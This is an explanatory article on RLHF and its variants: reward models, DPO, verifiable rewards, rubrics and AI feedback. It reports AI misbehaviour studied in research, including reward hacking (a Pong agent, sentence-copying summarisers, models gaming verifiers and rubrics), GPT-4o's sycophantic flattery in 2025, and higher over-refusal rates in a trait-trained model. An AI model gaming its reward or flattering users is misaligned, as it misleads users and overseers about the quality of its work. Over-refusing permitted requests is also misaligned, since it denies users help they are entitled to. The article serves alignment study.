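# Which parts of RLHF remain useful for aligning more capable AI systems

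## How RLHF works and what each part is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would choose, and the system then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF when a good result is easier to recognise than to define. For example, most people can tell which of two answers helped them more, even though nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, released in 2022, and developers have used some version of it to train most leading language models since then.

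RLHF combines several mechanisms that serve different purposes, and there is no reason to expect them all to become less useful at the same time as models improve. On some tasks, human comparisons might stop providing useful information while a limit on how far the model can drift from its starting point still helps, or the reverse. A developer training a more capable model therefore has to evaluate each mechanism separately.

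The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and chose the better clip. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 of these choices, collected in under an hour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, and added a penalty for drifting from the original model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples.

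*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced the recipe that became standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues moved from training models to write summaries to training them on the requests customers typed into OpenAI's interface, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

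### The pipeline

A pretrained language model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by training the model to imitate good answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is then the starting point for the policy, the model in training, which gives each possible response a probability. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, which the policy has to stay close to.

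In the next step, labellers compare responses to the same prompt. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Ranking takes less work than writing a demonstration, and labellers can judge answers they could not have written. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people were much more consistent when choosing the better of two clips than when scoring a single clip.

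People cannot judge every response that a model produces in training, so a reward model stands in for them. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. To get from numbers to choices, nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers the first is

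$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Chess ratings work the same way. The gap between two players' Elo points gives the odds of a win. If two responses have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to choose either. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the labeller chose. The loss is 0.31 if that response scored 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored 1 lower.

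The formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change its predictions. A reward model trained only on comparisons therefore cannot learn whether both responses were fine or both were terrible. The formula also assumes that evaluators almost never make mistakes when the difference is large, but people sometimes do. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answered at random.

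The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, without human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. The developer can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's output, retrain the reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning.

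### The objective and its optimum

Left to maximise the score alone, the policy would go wherever the reward model happens to give high numbers, including to text that no person would call good. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent text from unconstrained training even on a task as simple as writing cheerful continuations. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

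Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. For each response the policy now writes, we divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that ratio, measured in nats. Ziegler and colleagues held their cheerful-writing policy at 10 nats, at which a typical response is about 22,000 times as likely as it was before training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much is subtracted for each nat, and the subtracted term is called the KL penalty.

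This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, write the objective as one average over the policy's responses, of $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$. Some rearrangement turns that into a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and another distribution, $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best available policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

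$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the reward model puts one of them ahead by 1. Evaluators would choose that one 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies its odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, and writes it 88% of the time. With β at 0.1 the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the other response all but disappears. A mild majority preference among evaluators has become a near-certainty in the model's behaviour. (At β = 1 the policy would reproduce the evaluators' 73% exactly.)

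If the reference policy instead gives the favoured response only 1% and the other 99%, the favoured response's probability rises to about 7% at β = 0.5 and to more than 99% at β = 0.1. A lower β therefore lets the reward override the reference policy's probabilities more easily. But if the reference policy gives a response zero probability, no reward can raise that probability.

The policy shifts by the same factor of 7.4 or 22,000 even if the gap of 1 exists only because the reward model is wrong. Real training only approaches the optimum, however. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best attainable reward in one artificial task and found that their policies were well short of it after two million samples, though longer training made up most of the difference.

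Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues gave a third purpose. The labellers in their writing tasks judged only style, so the penalty was what kept the text coherent and on topic. None of these purposes requires the penalty to detect bad behaviour, and it doesn't, because it measures only how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and even a small change can be harmful.

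Training InstructGPT on human preferences made it worse at some standard language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into the preference training.

### Two variants: DPO and verifiable rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the closed-form solution around. If the best policy for a reward is known, then the reward can be read off the policy: it equals $\beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so that term, which is very expensive to compute, cancels. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the policy.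 Let $s(y)$ stand for $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, the score that the policy in training implicitly gives to a response. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{\,s(y_l) - s(y_w)}\right)$$

which is the reward model's loss from before, with $s$ in place of the reward. Training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes on pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. The comparisons, the Bradley-Terry assumption and the reference policy all survive. The developer does lose something, namely a separate scorer to test before the policy starts to learn from it. In its basic form DPO also works from a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy gets no verdict on the new kinds of response that it begins to write.

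Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model, and the human judgement behind it, with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective in the same form as above, including the KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the closed-form solution, the probability of every passing response rises by the same factor relative to every failing one. At β = 0.5, a policy that originally solved a problem 10% of the time would solve it 45% of the time, and the mix of methods among its correct solutions would stay the same.

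In the lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) describes the reward in RLVR as exact, with no proxy involved. It seems that the reward does measure exactly whether an output passes the check, but that passing the check is still a proxy for what developers want. A program can pass every test in a suite and still be wrong on inputs the suite leaves out, or be impossible to maintain.

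### Where the parts sit in 2026

Today's recipes still contain all of these parts, but in different proportions and a different order. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the changes. The Tulu 3 recipe used about a million supervised examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then a short run of RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, made RLVR the main stage of training. Its developers ran RLVR until performance levelled off, used the resulting model to generate a new supervised dataset of about 800,000 samples, and finished with a round of training that mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models.

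Several later recipes split the work among specialist models. Developers start from one fine-tuned model and train each specialist from it, using more supervised data and heavy reinforcement learning in that specialist's domain. They then merge the specialists by training a single final model to match them on responses that the final model writes itself. Xiaomi documented this approach first, for MiMo-V2-Flash. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten each. Laboratories are far from agreeing on this approach. GLM-5, for example, went through three stages of reinforcement learning before the merging step.

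Preference training remains the tool for qualities that can't be checked automatically, such as tone or the handling of a sensitive request. According to Lambert's lecture, much of the "human" feedback now comes from AI models, and human preferences still play a role but are no longer the industry's main focus. Many developers of reasoning models, however, have removed the KL penalty.

### Overoptimisation and reward hacking

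Developers care about the true reward, which is how well a response meets their real intention. This cannot be measured directly during training, so every version of RLHF optimises a proxy reward instead, such as a reward model's score, the result of a test suite or the verdict of an AI judge. The two rewards agree well enough at the start for the proxy to be useful, but they may stop agreeing once a policy has been heavily optimised for the proxy.

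Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. In a clear early example, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, from lightly to very heavily, and had labellers compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and by the end its scores were negatively correlated with those preferences.

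Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing what the developers intended. It often causes overoptimisation, but a policy can also get worse in diffuse ways, with no identifiable trick. In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reported further cases in the follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

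In a subtler case, Ziegler and colleagues found that the summarisers labellers liked best mostly copied whole sentences, in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Some labellers also seem to have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The error was in the labellers' judgements, which the reward model may have learned accurately.

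### Three questions to ask of each part

These cases went wrong in different places, which suggests asking the same three things of every part of the method:

1. Does it still work when the policy is stronger?
2. Does it work when the evaluators are weaker than the policy?
3. Is its failure visible?

A stronger policy can find responses that a weaker one would never have tried, including some that a reward model or test suite scores wrongly. Developers also use more compute to train it. Reinforcement learning for Stiennon and colleagues' largest summariser took about 7,700 GPU-hours. For DeepSeek R1 it took 147,000 GPU-hours on much faster chips, according to Lambert's textbook. A reward model good enough for the earlier run might well fail in the later one, even if excellent judges labelled its data.

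Weak evaluators are a separate problem, and they affect some parts of RLHF more than others. Comparisons depend entirely on evaluators' judgments, and a reward model or DPO-trained policy inherits their errors. A check against a known answer needs no evaluator during scoring, although someone had to supply the answer and decide that it was the right thing to check. The KL penalty compares two sets of probabilities without using evaluators' judgments, so bad judgments don't affect how it is calculated, but it can't correct them either.

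These failures differed in how easy they were to detect. Anyone watching the Pong agent could see that something was wrong. The decline that Stiennon and colleagues measured did not show up in the reward model's scores. They found it by going back to human labellers, who could still tell a good summary from a bad one. The copying was harder to catch. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues took this result as a warning and found the explanation by counting copied sentences, a measure that was not used in training.

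## Choosing which behaviour to train with preference comparisons

Counting copied sentences revealed something that the labellers' comparisons had missed. But most people can tell whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone, and no simple program can. Developers training a new model therefore first have to decide which signal to use for each behaviour. Their four main options are human comparisons, AI feedback guided by written principles, rubrics, and verifiable rewards. The prices of these signals differ enormously, but what each one fails to measure matters more, because optimisation tends to push the policy towards flaws that the signal doesn't detect.

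### What comparisons are good for

Comparisons suit cases with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better, because they demand little of the evaluator. The evaluator only has to notice which answer is better and can ignore whatever the two have in common, whereas scoring a single answer requires a stable idea of what a 6 out of 10 means, which two people rarely share. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, adds that AI models, like people, can pick the better of two answers long before they can write one as good. The field relies on this more as an intuition than as a measured result, though the consistency that Christiano and colleagues saw with video clips supports part of it.

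Preference comparisons only rank the answers on offer, so they are a poor way to express an absolute standard, such as never recommending a lethal dose.

Forced choices also hide near-ties, because a near-tie gets the same kind of label as a clear preference. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), AI judges scored answers one at a time and also picked winners from pairs. The average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both judges still picked winners, but on many questions the winner changed when they judged the same pair again.

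Comparing two answers can also magnify differences that shouldn't matter. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight AI judges on pairs of chat answers, rewriting the answer each judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The preference then flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the pair, against 9% when it scored each answer separately. Judges with 70 billion parameters or more did no better on average than those with 3 billion. On a second set of pairs, in which both answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons, but gave both answers the same score 85–93% of the time when scoring them separately.

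Scoring answers separately can miss small, real differences, and the judges were all AIs, so the percentages don't carry over to people. Still, it seems wise to allow ties, show each pair in both orders and discard pairs if the verdict changes with the order. None of this helps when a judge would have to redo the work to tell two answers apart, as with two long proofs, one of which has a subtle gap.

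Human comparisons are also expensive. Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that training works best with comparisons of answers from the current family of models, so each new model needs new data. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, with much of the early data thrown away.

### AI feedback guided by written principles

A developer can have an AI model make the comparisons instead. Anthropic introduced the best-known version in 2022 as Constitutional AI, named after the written list of principles, or constitution, that guides the model. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes two stages. In the first, the model answers a prompt, then revises its answer using a principle from the list, such as whether the answer encourages violence. After several revisions with different principles, the developer fine-tunes the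 model on the final version. In the second stage, a feedback model reads a prompt, some principles and two answers, and picks the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. The developer then trains a reward model on those choices, just as with human choices.

People still decide what counts as good, but they write down principles once instead of judging thousands of examples. Anyone can read the principles, and changing them doesn't require people to label new data. However, the principles may not cover a case, or the feedback model may misinterpret them.

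Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI comparison at less than one cent. A million comparisons would cost at least $1 million from people and under $10,000 from a model.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. If labellers choose wrongly at random 20% of the time, more labels will average those mistakes out. But if an AI judge favours the longer answer whenever two are equally good, more labels only teach the reward model that preference more precisely. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that AI judges are also biased towards their own answers and by the order in which answers appear.

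The rule probably overrates human judges. Lambert's own list of biases in human preference data includes flattery, length and formatting, and Ziegler and colleagues' labellers consistently rewarded copying. A better argument for human labels may be that people and AI judges make different mistakes. Lambert cites work in which the best results came from sending the hardest cases to people and the rest to a model.

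### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into a checklist for one particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric includes hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and looser principles, such as whether the description stirs curiosity. An AI judge decides which criteria the response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the verdicts into a reward like this:

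$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to a verifiable reward.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with several kinds of reward, and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on an AI judge's plain 1–10 score, and 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer. Training with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers gave 35.9%, about the same as human-written rubrics (34.8%), but rubrics the model wrote without reference answers gave 32.0%. In all these rubric runs, the judge read the whole checklist and gave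 one overall score instead of adding up the criteria. Because HealthBench also grades with rubrics, these results may overstate the benefit of rubric training. On a multiple-choice science test, rubric training beat plain scoring by a smaller margin, 7% in relative terms.

So a developer can automate most of the writing but still needs good reference answers. Grading adds more work. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and used 7 to 20 criteria, so judging each criterion separately takes 112 to 320 verdicts per prompt.

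One flaw of the weighted sum, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, is that a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. For example, a rubric might have one essential item, two important ones and four optional ones, with Gunjal and colleagues' weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. A response that misses only the essential item scores 72%, while one that misses only the four optional items scores 67%. Training would favour the first response, even if the essential item was the correct diagnosis. A developer can avoid this by making critical items mandatory.

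Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two other ways rubrics fail. They trained models with either a weak or a strong AI grader, and had three frontier models check the grader's decisions. With the weak grader on medical questions, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. Often a rejected criterion required two things and the response contained only one. The weak grader's score kept rising, but the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

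Using the strong grader did not fix the second problem. Judges who used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded including particular content, so adding claims raised the score and adding a wrong one usually did not lower it. This explanation fits the pattern, though the evidence for it is only correlational. The comparison without a rubric exposed the failure, and a developer could run the same test on any rubric-trained model.

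### Verifiable rewards

An automatic check takes almost no work per response once someone has written the problems, answers and tests. It misses anything the developer wanted but did not build into it.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that required inferring a general rule from examples, such as that trains carrying red cars go east. The check tested only whether the output labelled the given examples correctly, so a list of the individual trains and their directions also passed. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no RLVR training, did not. A person comparing a rule with a list would probably have seen the difference at once.

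Rubrics can fill some of these gaps. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions with correct final answers. It also cites a recipe that combined verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions and did better than either alone.

Code-based checks can also produce preference data. Lambert's example is the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." The developer samples one answer to the full prompt and one to the prompt without its second sentence, then uses code to confirm which answer is all lowercase. The pair can be used directly for DPO.

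### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with an added reward based on easily collected data, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. The existing reward had been working, but the combination made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that ChatGPT models train on a mix of reward signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answers, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave.

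Unlike a labeller comparing answers, a user who gives these ratings sees only one answer and also wrote the prompt, often with a stake in hearing a particular reply. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since separating the roles might reduce sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

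OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning will always optimise whichever objective is easiest to improve. That is plausible here, since agreeing with someone is easier than being right. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the post-mortem includes no experiment that removes only the new reward.

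Before launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward and was very unlikely to expose a bias they shared. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they weren't specifically looking for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment test for it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive user signals and later said this was the wrong decision.

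The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional early-access phase for some models. None of the announced changes removes user feedback from the reward. OpenAI still considers this feedback useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Thumbs-down ratings are therefore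 good for detecting problems, but the episode gives much less reason to train a model to maximise thumbs-up ratings.

### OpenAI's study of beneficial traits

A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a more deliberate way of rewarding good conduct. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious harm, and corrigibility, meaning openness to correction and shutdown. A language model wrote realistic conversations that each tested one of these traits in one of twelve domains. A test of caution might involve a risky firmware update or a patient coming off medication.

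Each conversation had its own criteria for what a response should do and which failures it should avoid, so the reward was closer to a rubric than to a comparison. The paper does not say who or what applied the criteria during training. This omission is unfortunate because the quality of the grader mattered so much to Mahmoud and colleagues' results.

The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on only the standard mix, using the same compute. On new conversations of the same kind, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The mean improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Scores on science,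 mathematics and coding tests did not fall.

The gains extended well beyond the training domains. A model given trait training only in health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another model, whose trait training left out health and science, still improved on health evaluations.

In another control, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait reward improved seven, so realistic scenarios were not enough without criteria that named the desired conduct.

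Jagadeesh and colleagues applied adversarial pressure by prompting the models to give bad medical guidance. The baseline's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. A prompt encouraging careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply become harder to steer. The researchers also fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice. On three alignment evaluations outside health, the trait-trained model's score dropped 0.26 points less on average than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resilience may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits.

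The trait-trained model also refused more often, which makes its scores harder to interpret. It refused 24% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, up from 13%, and 2.7% of everyday chats, up from 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues reply that among prompts both models answered, scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average. But seven of the 20 evaluations measure the trained traits. Without those seven, the average gain is about 0.06. The gain on the test for scheming is almost zero, so refusals may well account for part of the improvement there.

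The trait-trained model may also have behaved better because it recognised the tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used real production data, and the model still did better on 14 of those 16, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points. This makes test recognition less likely to be the whole explanation. No run used preference comparisons on the same conversations, so the study can't show whether criteria work better than comparisons by evaluators who know which traits to look for.

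### What developers disclose

Leading developers say little about how they divide training among these signals. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. OpenAI's post-mortem lists the kinds of reward it uses but not their weights, and the 5% figure in the traits study comes from an experiment rather than a released model. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models, but this does not show how many comparisons come from people.

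NVIDIA is more open than most developers. Lambert reports that it trained models such as Nemotron Nano 3 on a mix of human preferences collected through the vendor Scale AI and feedback from language models, and that it has published large human preference datasets called HelpSteer. The openly documented Tulu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 recipes all include DPO. But as of 2026, no open model comes with both all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Rubrics are now an established way to train skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality, but Lambert gives no figure for their share either.

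Academic studies often find that AI preference data works about as well as human data, but companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. No published study has settled the question, and both could be right. Some of the most favourable academic results come from chat evaluations alone, where AI feedback does well, while companies may need human data for finer control over a product's behaviour.

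### Which signal for which behaviour

A developer will usually need several signals at once. For each kind of behaviour, the table lists a signal to start with and a test that does not depend on that signal.

| Behaviour | Start with | Main cost | What it tends to miss | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results that a program can check, such as code or a final answer | Verifiable reward | Writing problems, answers and tests | Anything outside the check, such as a general rule or readable code | People read a sample of passing outputs |
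| Expert answers with several known requirements | Rubric for each prompt, with critical items mandatory and a strong grader | Reference answers and many grading calls | Errors and padding that no criterion penalises | Judges without the rubric compare the model with its earlier version |
| Conduct that the developer can describe, such as honesty or openness to correction | AI feedback or criteria based on written principles | Writing principles, then under one cent per AI comparison | Cases the principles omit, and the AI judge's own biases | Human review of hard cases, and refusal rates in everyday chats |
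| Tone, clarity and taste | Human comparisons, with ties allowed | $1 to more than $10 per comparison | Whether both answers are bad, and biases that labellers share | Expert testers, and counts of length, copying and flattery |
| User satisfaction | Thumbs ratings as an alarm, with little or no weight in the reward | Almost nothing | Accuracy and the user's longer-term interests | Sycophancy tests that can block a launch |

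## Training a reward model and checking how far to trust it

A developer who relies on comparisons for tone or taste needs a reward model that can score millions of responses nobody has compared. Training a reward model is routine, but deciding whether to train a policy on its scores is harder. The usual measure, accuracy on comparisons held out from training, is a weak guide.

### What one score loses when annotators disagree

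During training, each recorded choice raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the other. The size of the update is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so less expected choices change the scores more. If annotators choose response A over response B 60% of the time, the updates cancel out once the model predicts 60%, because six choices in ten widen A's lead by 0.4 and four in ten narrow it by 0.6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score is then higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More comparisons make this estimate more precise but don't change the value it converges to.

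Now suppose that 60% of annotators slightly prefer A, valuing it at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 5. A's average value is 0.6 and B's is 2. The annotators still choose A 60% of the time, so the reward model still scores A 0.41 higher than B. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes A 98% of the time, for an average value of about 0.62. The comparisons would be the same if the second group valued B at 500.

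*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, US federal aid for low-income students, so training on their choices removes information that matters a great deal to the minority.

They proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each candidate by its average win rate against the others, which isn't the same as majority rule. Suppose the developer adds a response C that everyone finds slightly worse than B, but that the 40% of people who prefer B to A also prefer to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C, for an average of 70%, so the reward model now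 ranks B above A even though nobody has changed their mind about either. The mix of responses in the dataset can therefore determine which one the policy learns to write.

No method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order of the average values. Comparisons do give the right order if annotators' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response, as with ordinary slips. They can give the wrong order when some responses matter much more to some people than to others. Averages also aren't obviously the right target, since a small group with extreme preferences can dominate them.

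The simplest remedy is to record the missing information. If annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, the developer can label each pair with its criterion, train a reward model for each criterion, and decide openly how to weigh the two. Fitting a model to ratings instead of choices would recover the averages in theory, but only if people use the rating scale in the same way.

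When nobody recorded the missing information, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted probability that A beats B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. A wide distribution flags a response on which annotators' standards conflict, and the developer can then reward a low percentile of the distribution instead of its mean.

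They tested this on a dataset that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, using jailbreak prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. Taking the 1st percentile of the fixed-scores version cut this to 13.4%, but accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment compared only reward models and did not train a policy. A cautious score would also probably not help the Pell Grant information, because annotators disagree on that kind of response.

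### Why accurate reward models can be poor teachers

Accuracy measures how often the reward model ranks two responses correctly, not how far apart it scores them, but reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores. If the policy samples several responses to a prompt and they all get nearly the same score, training barely changes the policy, even if the ranking is perfect.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy. They proved a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times higher.

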